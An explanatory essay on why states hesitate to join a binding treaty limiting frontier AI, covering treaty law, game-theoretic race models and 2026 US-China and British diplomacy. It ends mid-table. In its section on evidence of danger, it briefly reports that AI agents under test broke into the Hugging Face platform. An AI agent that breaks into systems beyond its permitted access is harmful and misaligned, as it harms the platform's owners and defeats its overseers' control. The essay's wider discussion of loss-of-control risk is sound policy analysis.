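# The first-mover problem in forming a binding international agreement on AI development

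## What does joining a binding AI agreement involve, and why does the order matter?

A binding international agreement on AI development would be a treaty in which states accept legal limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose systems and the work of building stronger ones. No such treaty exists. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China have agreed on a safety channel, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they have agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither commitment caps either country's AI development.

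A cap on AI development would serve its members best if every state able to build frontier systems accepted it. But states rarely accept a treaty on the same day, and the first-mover problem is that a state that stops early may lose ground to those still building.

In treaty-making, the first mover, or early joiner, is the state that accepts limits before any treaty binds its rivals. Writers on AI races usually use "first mover" to mean the opposite player. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine whether rival powers could rationally halt work on superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant thinking. In that paper, the "first-mover advantage" is what a state gains by building superintelligence before its rivals. Roussel and colleagues also call it the winner's advantage, which is the clearer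 name.

### What a limit could restrict

The most obvious thing for a treaty to limit is the computation used to train a model, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² FLOP, ban further training of existing models above 10²³, and ban all training above 10²⁴, but people could keep using existing models. The ceiling is well below the frontier, since developers had already trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP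 by 2025.

AI can keep improving under a cap on computation, however, because algorithms become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years at that pace, a developer could do under the cap what once took twenty-seven times as much computation. Their draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or undermine verification. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a compute cap without such research restrictions and accepts that AI would keep improving. An agreement to limit AI can thus mean anything from slowing development to nearly stopping it, and joining requires a larger sacrifice when the limit is stricter.

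The MIRI draft would also require any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, to be moved into a monitored facility. Members would use export controls to keep AI chips and chip-making equipment out of non-member states.

People who want a limit on AI development mostly argue from the danger of losing control of it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey measures experts' worry better than the risk itself, but Scher and colleagues argue that governments accept nothing near a 10% risk in any other field. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* adds that research into controlling such systems is falling behind their growing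 abilities.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal also has drawbacks: it would forgo benefits, give away the American lead, put secrets at risk during inspections, and cause losses for industry and financial markets. Roussel and colleagues quote critics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who warn that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That objection concerns one country stopping alone and leaves open whether all countries should stop together.

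Officials also disagree. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Two months earlier, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union had launched a call for control of frontier models. Neither Washington nor Beijing signed it, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). By the end of October, more than 30 leaders backed it, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want mandatory testing, outside review and perhaps a UN body to verify compliance, which is much milder than a ceiling on training.

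### From negotiation to withdrawal

The law of treaties determines what a state owes at each stage of joining an agreement. Most of its rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980).

A state owes nothing under a treaty while it is still negotiating the text. A treaty on a grave matter normally requires ratification as well as signature, and the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that a signature subject to ratification does not yet express consent to the treaty's terms. It does oblige the signatory to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. This first obligation is limited, because under the Vienna Convention it ends once the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. How far the duty would reach in AI is uncertain. A giant training run rushed through before the ceiling took effect would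 arguably breach it, but an ordinary run that a company had planned for years might not.

Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound. The interval between signature and ratification gives the government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that has ratified is called a contracting state, and it becomes a party only when the treaty enters into force for it. The ceiling on training, the inspections and the chip controls then become legal duties. The substantial sacrifice therefore comes at entry into force, unless the text or the negotiating states provide for the treaty to apply provisionally before then. The political sacrifice can come sooner, if a government ratifies and closes a programme before enough other states have ratified to bring the treaty into force.

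The trigger for entry into force therefore matters a great deal. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that doesn't specify one enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented. No state has to go first under that default, but any one of them can block the treaty indefinitely. Drafters of large treaties commonly set a fixed number of ratifications instead, and sometimes require that certain kinds of states be among them, so that the delay might protect early joiners. The wait can be long, and the Vienna Convention itself did not enter into force until January 1980. A state that ratifies a treaty already in force is bound from the date of its consent, so it has the chance to see how the obligations affect other states before accepting them.

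A state leaves a treaty under the treaty's own terms. If the treaty has no withdrawal terms, a party generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and even then it must give twelve months' notice. MIRI's draft also requires twelve months' notice, during which the other members may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. Unless its text says otherwise, a treaty does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number that brought it into force, so a state that joined because it would have forty partners could still be bound when only twenty remain. A treaty does not bind outsiders without their consent.

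### Joining and complying

A state joins an agreement publicly, on a specific date. Whether it then complies depends on what happens in data centres and laboratories, much of which is not publicly visible. A state can join and then cheat, or it can voluntarily limit its AI development without ever signing.

A country that joins early faces the risk that its rivals may stay out and build AI openly, or join and build it in secret. Further ratifications help with the first risk but not the second, which calls for inspections and a penalty for cheating.

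Some proposals would enforce the agreement by giving members digital keys to one another's AI hardware, so that any member could halt the others. Finke assumes that no such system exists. Material punishments would then only weakly constrain the great powers, and their main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to their reputation. He adds that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trade with states that lack it, which is far from certain. A government that believed it was months from a decisive lead might well accept the damage to its reputation.

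If one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, the Vienna Convention allows any of them to suspend its own obligations. But a compliant party must first discover the breach, and suspending its obligations does not recover the time it has lost to the violator.

### Two games, and what changes when one side moves first

In a collective action problem, each member of a group does what is best for itself, and everyone ends up worse off than they could have been by cooperating. Free-riding is a common cause. If restraint by some states averts a catastrophe, the states that kept building AI are spared too, so each state is tempted to leave the restraint to others.

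Game theory can describe this temptation precisely. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would gain by switching alone. So a game can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be any player's favourite outcome.

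In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) applies this to two players, companies or countries, who must each decide whether to let an AI system design its own improved successors. A player that goes ahead gains 1. Each project also does expected damage *r* to both players, so if both go ahead, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*. The table below shows the payoffs when *r* is 3/4, with A's payoff first in each cell.

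| | B builds | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A refrains** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

If B builds, A loses 1/2 by building and 3/4 by refraining, so A builds. If B refrains, A gains 1/4 by building and nothing by refraining, so A still builds. The same reasoning holds for B, so both build and each loses 1/2, although neither would have lost anything if both had refrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and in Conitzer's set-up it appears whenever *r* lies between 1/2 and 1. When the danger is below that range, both are better off building, and when it is above, building hurts even the builder.

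He then changes one assumption. Perhaps the damage does not add up, because a single disastrous project ruins everything and a second has nothing left to ruin. With *r* at 3/2 the payoffs become:

| | B builds | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A refrains** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If B builds, A still does better to build (−1/2 against −3/2), since the harm will happen anyway and building at least brings A the benefit. If B refrains, A now does better to refrain (0 against −1/2). There are two equilibria, one in which both build and one in which neither does. This is a trust game, traditionally called the stag hunt, which is the name Conitzer uses.

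In both tables the players choose at the same time, but a treaty allows one of them to go first, in view of the other. Whether a player should stop first depends on the game. If A stops publicly, in a way it cannot quickly reverse, B's best reply in the prisoner's dilemma is to build, which leaves A with −3/4, worse than if it had raced. In the trust game, B's best reply is to stop too, and A gets 0, the best result in the table.

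So going first can be a mistake or can secure the agreement, and A has to decide without being sure of B's payoffs. Conitzer chose his numbers to show the game's structure, not to estimate the danger, and he thinks the actual damage probably lies between his two assumptions. The subject of a negotiation doesn't determine which game it is, either. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, presents a limit on autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A treaty on frontier AI has elements of both games.

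### Who would be giving up what

The players in those tables are identical. States are not, and for this purpose they fall into roughly four kinds.

The United States leads, with models that Finke estimates are around seven months ahead of China's. By joining, it would give up that lead and its good odds of gaining the winner's advantage. China, the close rival, would give up its chance to overtake the United States.

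Countries that supply AI chips, or the equipment and memory they depend on, would give up export sales and the freedom to choose their customers by joining. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. High-bandwidth memory also comes from only a few makers. The United States is both a supplier, as Nvidia's home, and a leader in AI development.

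Other states have little frontier AI, so they would mainly give up the option of building it later, along with some control over large data centres at home. Most of them would lose little by ratifying early, but their ratification would also prevent very little frontier development. The two governments whose restraint would have the most effect also have the most to lose by offering it first.

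## Why have states held back from going first?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the draft treaty, has published a list of ways that states outside an agreement could harm its members. The list is partly a concession, since the team supports the treaty and thinks it could cope with outsiders. Most of the harms are worst at the start, when there are few members, and different harms affect different kinds of state.

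### What early restraint costs, and whom

The most obvious drawback of going first is losing ground to a rival. If the leading country halts alone, the team argues, the country in second place will catch up and carry on. The leader would lose its position, and AI development would be delayed by perhaps seven months, which is Finke's estimate of the American lead. This drawback applies mainly to the United States, but the gap also affects China's choice. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

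Researchers could also move to non-member states. Few people can advance frontier AI, so the team argues that even a handful of departures would disproportionately help programmes there. The loss would fall mainly on the United States and China, which employ many of these people now. The team proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, discouraging those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, and threatening arrest for dangerous work done abroad. Democracies might find the last two hard to defend at home.

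A country that goes first risks seeing its AI companies undercut, even if it has no frontier laboratory. Safety rules cost money, and foreign competitors that ignore them can charge less. The team expects the disadvantaged firms to lobby their governments against joining. Firms in countries outside the agreement would lobby too, because they could make huge profits by working close to superintelligence and would not have to pay for a catastrophe. Even responsible firms would then be wary of accepting limits.

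Companies describe their own position this way. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, who could order some restraint, so the statement is good evidence that competition worries them but weaker evidence that it leaves them no choice.

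Members would also have to pay to monitor outsiders, including harmless ones, and this burden is heaviest for those that join early. If 100 states either need monitoring or can help with it, and monitoring each outsider costs 1 unit, then with ten members, each member would pay 9 units to cover the 90 outsiders. With fifty members, each would pay 1 unit to cover the other 50. The MIRI team expects small countries to hesitate most over this expense, since it is large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure. It hopes that the United States and China will join early and do the most expensive monitoring. That would help small countries, but it also gives them a reason to wait for the two large ones.

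Outsiders could also reduce the value of members' restraint without building anything dangerous themselves. Their research on chips and algorithms would reduce the hardware needed for a forbidden system, although the team thinks a state with little computing power would need many years to cancel the members' advantage this way. They could also host secret projects for members that want to cheat, which would damage trust among members. And if an outsider rushed to build superintelligence, members with their own hardware might doubt that anyone could stop it and leave the treaty to compete.

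Going first also weakens a state's negotiating position, a drawback that is not on the team's list. A state can bargain with a promise to stop, but it has less to offer once it has already stopped. The United States, China and the countries that supply AI chips have the most leverage to lose, while a state with no frontier laboratory and no part in the chip industry has hardly any.

### How a rival can offset one country's restraint

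*Global Environmental Problems* (1991), by the economist Michael Hoel, analyses the first-mover problem for pollution. In its model, each country weighs the cost of its own emissions cuts against the benefit of a cleaner environment, which depends on everyone's cuts. Suppose one country cuts more than its own interest requires, perhaps to set an example. Because the environment is now cleaner, further cuts are worth less to its neighbour, so the neighbour cuts less. Total pollution still falls, but by less than the first country's extra cuts.

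Some invented numbers show how this could work for AI. Countries A and B each choose an amount of restraint. The benefit to each country of another unit of restraint, by either one, is 12 minus the total so far. The burden on the country supplying that unit equals the restraint it has already undertaken. Each country therefore adds restraint until the burden of the next unit equals its benefit. This means B subtracts A's restraint from 12 and chooses half of the result. A follows the same rule, so if neither tries to lead, both settle on 4.

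Now let A commit itself to 6. B's best choice falls from 4 to 3, and the total rises from 8 to 9, so B has cancelled half of A's extra effort. The table adds up what each country gains from the total and subtracts the cost of its own restraint. (In symbols, a total of *Q* is worth 12*Q* − *Q*²/2 to each country, and a country's own restraint *q* costs it *q*²/2.)

| | A's restraint | B's restraint | Total | A's net gain | B's net gain |
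|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither leads | 4 | 4 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| A goes first | 6 | 3 | 9 | 49.5 | 63 |
| Best equal deal | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |

Going first leaves A 6.5 worse off and B 7 better off, and it also ruins A's chance of an equal deal. Before A moved, B would have gained from a deal at 4.8 each, which is worth 57.6 to each country. Once A is committed to 6 whatever happens, B gets 63 without a deal, so it would reject the equal one. Hoel found that this loss of bargaining power can make negotiations end with more pollution than if the first country had saved its cuts for the talks. A would keep its leverage only if B believed that A would resume building after failed talks.

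Hoel's model may understate the problem for AI, or it may not apply. In the model, B relaxes only because A has already removed part of the danger. In an AI race, A's withdrawal also leaves the winner's advantage open to B, which could make B build faster than before. But B may be building largely because it fears A, in which case A's restraint would give B a reason to slow down. The model leaves out this fear, so it fits the prisoner's dilemma much better than the trust game.

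### How going first could persuade others

In Hoel's model, both countries know what restraint is worth. Benjamin Hermalin's *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998) drops that assumption. It models a team whose members share what they produce, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Only the leader knows how valuable the work is. She wants the others to work hard in any case, so they have no reason to believe her when she says it's valuable. But if they see her work hard first, they can infer that the work is valuable, because otherwise the effort wouldn't have been worthwhile for her.

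A government that understood the dangers of AI better than its rivals could lead in the same way. Suppose it loses 5 by halting its own programme and gains something if its rival halts too. That gain is 3 if the danger is small and 10 if the danger is large. When the danger is small, the government would lose 2 overall by halting even if the rival followed, so it keeps building. When the danger is large, it would gain 5 overall if the rival followed. A rival that understands these incentives can therefore infer from a halt that the danger is large, which it could not have inferred from a speech.

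Hermalin also found that the team can do better this way than if everyone had known the truth from the beginning, because the leader has to work harder to convince the others, and her extra work makes up for some of the free-riding.

Hermalin's followers want to do more of the work when they learn that it is valuable, but a rival in an AI race that learns that AI is dangerous may also learn that it is powerful. A sudden American halt might suggest to Beijing that a decisive system was close. The rival would also need to see that the halt was real. A halt is convincing only if it requires a large sacrifice, so a country with no frontier programme can't prove much by forgoing one.

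Whether a first mover faces Hoel's problem or has Hermalin's opportunity depends largely on what its rival already knows. If Washington and Beijing have the same evidence and interpret it the same way, neither can teach the other anything by stopping. But if one of them underestimates the danger because it lacks information, the other's sacrifice could change its mind.

### What governments had done by early December 2026

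Governments talked a great deal about frontier AI in 2026 but did little to limit it. President Trump and President Xi had already discussed guardrails once that year when they prepared to meet again in September, but Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they had signed nothing. Before the summit, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spent about eight hours in New York negotiating with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and one of their subjects was a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

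The summit produced two arrangements, the safety channel for AI-related incidents and a regular exchange that Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports the channel and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) cites the White House as saying that the dialogue would meet by November.

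The channel still needed working rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. McGuire thought relations between the two countries might not allow much more than the September results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Bessent later announced their agreement on military AI in a television interview, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how to monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and Bessent stressed that the understanding would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage.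 The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Trump himself spoke both against and in favor of international limits on AI that week. In his Shenzhen remarks against global rules, he called AI "almost completely good", according to VOA. A day after meeting Xi, he told reporters in Washington that the two of them would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

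Britain has tried a different route, through the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control and that he wanted the G20 to agree on a compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four principles of the proposed "Manchester Compact": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of developers, and public benefit. None of them sets a limit on AI training. The leaders' summit that would adopt the compact is scheduled for 27 and 28 November 2027, although Burnham said the world couldn't wait that long to act.

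Officials in London doubt that they can get a binding agreement on AI. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes a two-stage plan. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal global agreement would come later and probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

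Washington's most recent step was domestic. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Do the early signatories have the least to give up?

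The closest thing to a group of early joiners is the original 22 leaders who backed the September call for control of frontier models, listed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They come from the European Commission and from countries such as Norway, Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The list includes no one from either of the two leading AI powers, from Taiwan, or from South Korea, which is a major source of memory for AI chips.

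That fits the suspicion that states sign early when they have little to lose, but the Netherlands fits it less well. As the home of ASML, it would give up valuable exports under a treaty like MIRI's. But the call includes nothing about exports, so the Dutch prime minister could sign it without accepting that loss.

Signing required little of the 22 signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding regulation and sets no technical thresholds, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds that it does not openly propose slowing AI down. The statement shows which leaders want international oversight, but it reveals very little about which of them would accept a burdensome limit before their rivals did.

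Some states with little to give up also stayed away. India, Japan and Britain were all missing from the original list, although none of them leads in frontier AI. The Tribune suggests that India preferred to keep its options open, having argued for some time that AI governance must not freeze the gap between countries with and without advanced AI. For a state in that position, the option to build advanced AI later may be worth more than its present industry would suggest.

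The signatories may have had a better reason for joining than how little it required of them. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore joined because AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. A country without frontier laboratories is exposed to other countries' accidents and can do little about them alone, so it would want an agreement even if signing involved some sacrifice. The September list doesn't show whether countries signed for that reason or only as a symbolic gesture, because signing required no real sacrifice.

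### Would some governments stay out in any case?

Everything so far assumes that governments want a limit but are afraid to accept it first. Some may not want one. A government that thinks the danger is small, or that a treaty would do more harm than AI, would stay out even if every other state had joined and was complying.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue for staying out of such treaties. They cite the benefits of American leadership in AI for defence, productivity and health care, and consider fears about AI's effects on democracy and on weapons of mass destruction overblown. They also doubt that countries could agree on what to require, since people disagree about what a safe or "aligned" AI system is even within one country. They add that an international definition might restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.

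They also argue that checking an AI treaty would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which competing states are unlikely to grant. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require scarce and bulky materials that inspectors can track. They say that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and conclude that a treaty would never bind "illiberal nations" and that other countries would use American restraint to catch up or race ahead.

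So McBride and Thierer give both explanations. If inspectors could prove that China had stopped, the argument about cheating would be much weaker, but the claims that the danger is exaggerated and that a treaty would threaten free speech would be unaffected.

The MIRI team's essay answers several of these points, though not as a direct reply. Under its proposed treaty, inspectors would mainly monitor chips, so they would not have to judge whether a model's values were sound. A ceiling counted in operations also avoids the dispute over what "aligned" means. The team argues that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies could deny advanced chips to states that refuse to join, because so few companies make the chips.

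These are reasonable answers on verification, but they assume that China is in the coalition, which McBride and Thierer doubt. The treaty's limits on research would also be much harder to check than its limits on chips. The nuclear precedents the team offers are mixed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built its weapons and endured severe sanctions, which shows that other states can punish outsiders but that a determined state may carry on anyway.

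Evidence about the danger has changed since McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports on a letter released in November by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It called its view highly uncertain, and a break-in is far less serious than human extinction. Still, the risk is now harder to dismiss as speculation. That doesn't mean states would comply with a treaty, and a government may want these systems more because they are capable of such attacks.

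### Telling hesitation from disagreement

A conditional offer would be the most direct evidence that a government is holding back only because of its rivals. Such a government should be willing to name limits it would accept if its rivals did too, since the offer commits it to little unless they agree. A government that opposes limits in principle would refuse to make the offer. Trump's opposition to global rules sounds like a refusal in principle, and The Tribune reports that he has called the wider alarm about AI a "hoax". But he has also given a strategic reason, that regulation would help China to lead, and the guardrails he announced with Xi would be joint. If they restrict AI development in both countries, that would suggest that fear of going first explains more of his earlier resistance than it now seems to.

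China's position is also hard to interpret. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The Tribune sees such language as a way to claim the high ground on governance "while conceding nothing on capability". An offer from Beijing to accept inspections if Washington did too would test that judgement.

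Spending can also help show whether a government is holding back because it expects others to cheat or because it thinks the danger is trivial, since only the first kind has good reason to fund ways to detect cheating. Safety measures that give rivals no advantage are evidence too, because a government would adopt them only if it took some of the risk seriously. The White House accord may be one such measure, though its demands are modest and the companies' commitments are voluntary.

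Changes over time may be better evidence of why states hold back than their statements are. A new incident can change what a government believes about the danger while its rivals' positions stay much the same, and a new government can bring different beliefs while the rivalry continues. The United States offers a weak example of such a change in government. The Biden administration signed a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, and its successor has opposed international regulation. That looks like a difference in beliefs, but the treaty contained broad principles, so signing it didn't show whether Biden would have accepted a burdensome limit before China did.

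According to the account relayed by enikos.gr, Burnham had shown little interest in AI when he took office in July 2026, and warnings from colleagues and intelligence officials gradually changed his mind. Then, in late November, a cyberattack shut down services at Britain's welfare ministry. The government believes the attackers used AI, and one person familiar with the matter said the attack convinced Burnham that things were getting serious. Within days he was calling for global safeguards. Britain's rivals had not changed much in that time, so his lower estimate of the danger must have been part of what held him back before.

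Even so, his government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government may fear losing business to less regulated countries, or it may simply prefer common rules. Britain could show which reason applies by drafting the law now and naming the other countries that would have to act before it took effect.

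## Between two rivals, when does it pay to pause alone, together or not at all?

A government whose only reason not to pause is fear of going first would stop building AI if its rival stopped, but one that isn't worried enough about AI would continue anyway. Several researchers have modelled a race between two countries to find when each case applies, and the answer depends largely on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win.

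Their models descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Roussel and colleagues credit it as the first formal account of how competition to build superintelligence could become a race to the bottom, in which each side skimps on safety to get ahead. The paper also suggested that disaster can become more likely when rivals know more about each other's progress. One possible reason is that a team that knows it is just behind can see that a little less caution would put it in front.

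That model doesn't settle whether a state would accept a treaty. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out that the model omits the players' reasons for investing in the race. In the model, a player's loss from a catastrophe also can't exceed the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit and have players choose between racing and pausing, instead of choosing a level of caution on a sliding scale. Most of what is new in their results comes from those two changes.

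### What a state weighs before it pauses

A preprint by Roussel and colleagues, which has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each decide once, simultaneously, whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. One may be ahead, and Δ measures its lead in computing power, research progress and economic output combined. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control, C, is a multiple of the benefit of a safe win, so C = 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. Both states suffer that harm, whichever causes it.

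The last quantity, σ, stands for technological uncertainty. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so in practice σ measures how loosely capability and haste determine the winner. A slight edge nearly decides the race when σ is small, and the outcome gets closer to a coin toss as σ grows.

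A state that races and wins has a safety level, *s*, of 0.85, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this on surveys of AI researchers. It exceeds the usual median forecast for human extinction, around 5%, because it also covers outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. Each state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + P(lose) × [*s′*(1 − W) − (1 − *s′*)C]

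where *s* is its own safety level and *s′* is its rival's. A winner gains 1 if its system stays under control and loses C if it doesn't. A loser gets whatever the winner's advantage leaves over, and it still suffers the catastrophe if the winner loses control.

A paused state can still win in this model. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win later. The pause is therefore closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to MIRI's ban, under which nobody would win while it lasted. Roussel and colleagues don't estimate what such a ban would be worth to either state.

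They derive two thresholds for each state from these payoffs. Above the lower threshold, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it does best to pause even if its rival races. Let L be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ be the boost from racing against a paused rival. The thresholds are then:

- match a rival's pause when C exceeds W/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*b*)) × L − 1
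- pause alone when C exceeds *s*W/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*b*) − 1) × L − 1

For the leader, L is 1/(1 + exp(Δ/σ)). The laggard's L is 1 minus that number.

### When the rivals are equal

Suppose neither state is ahead, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. Then L is 0.5 and *b* is 1.5. The lower threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6, and the higher one is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9.

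If both governments judge C to be below 1.6, each races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a state that paused first would fall behind. If both judge C to be above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, so neither needs a treaty to pause. The first-mover problem proper arises when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, where each state wants to pause if its rival does and to race if its rival doesn't. The table shows the payoffs when C is 4, with the first state's payoff first.

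| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **State races** | −0.18, −0.18 | 0.20, −0.31 |
| **State pauses** | −0.31, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50 |

This is a trust game, and the amount of trust it requires varies a lot within the range. Roussel and colleagues don't calculate that amount, but it follows from their formulas. When C is 2, a state that must choose without seeing its rival's choice should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least about 79% likely to pause too. When C is 4, a 31% chance is enough, and when C is 8, a 3% chance is enough. So as a government's fear of catastrophe grew, it could become much more willing to take the first step long before it was willing to pause alone.

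As in Conitzer's trust game, if one state visibly paused first, an equal rival would pause too. In this model, that holds whenever C is above 1.6. But if the rival's own C were actually 1, it would race, and the state that paused first would have given up most of its chance of winning.

The thresholds also depend on the other assumptions. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, an equal state matches a pause above about 0.8 and pauses alone above about 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold for pausing alone even more, from 8.9 to about 2.2, because racing then gives a state little edge. An agreement would therefore become harder to reach as states grew more confident that extra effort would win the race.

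American officials talk as though the winner's advantage were as large as possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies the model to remarks by Trump ("Whoever wins AI, wins") and by Bessent, who said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If they believe this, the range in which the United States would accept a pause is as narrow as the model allows. Chinese planning documents sound similar. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* reports that AI is central to the latest five-year plan, which urges China to take the lead in science and technology.

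### When one state is ahead

If one state has a lead of 0.2 and everything else stays the same, the leader wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. The leader always does best to match a pause, and it pauses alone once C exceeds about 1.35. The laggard matches a pause only when C exceeds about 3.56, and it pauses alone only when C is more than 16.

The leader is much more willing to pause alone than a state level with its rival, because its pause removes more of the danger. If both sides race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If only the leader pauses, its chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, but the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%, because the side still racing recklessly wins only 38% of the time. If one of two equal states paused alone, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 12%, and that state's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 18%.

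The laggard has more reason to race than the leader, because racing while the leader waits raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. So when C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a world Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. In Preemption both states race, in Trust either both race or both pause, and in Safe Harmony both pause. The table shows which world the two states are in for three different leads.

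| Lead | Leader pauses alone above | Laggard matches a pause above | Outcome if C = 2 | Outcome if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.86 | 1.59 | Trust | Trust |
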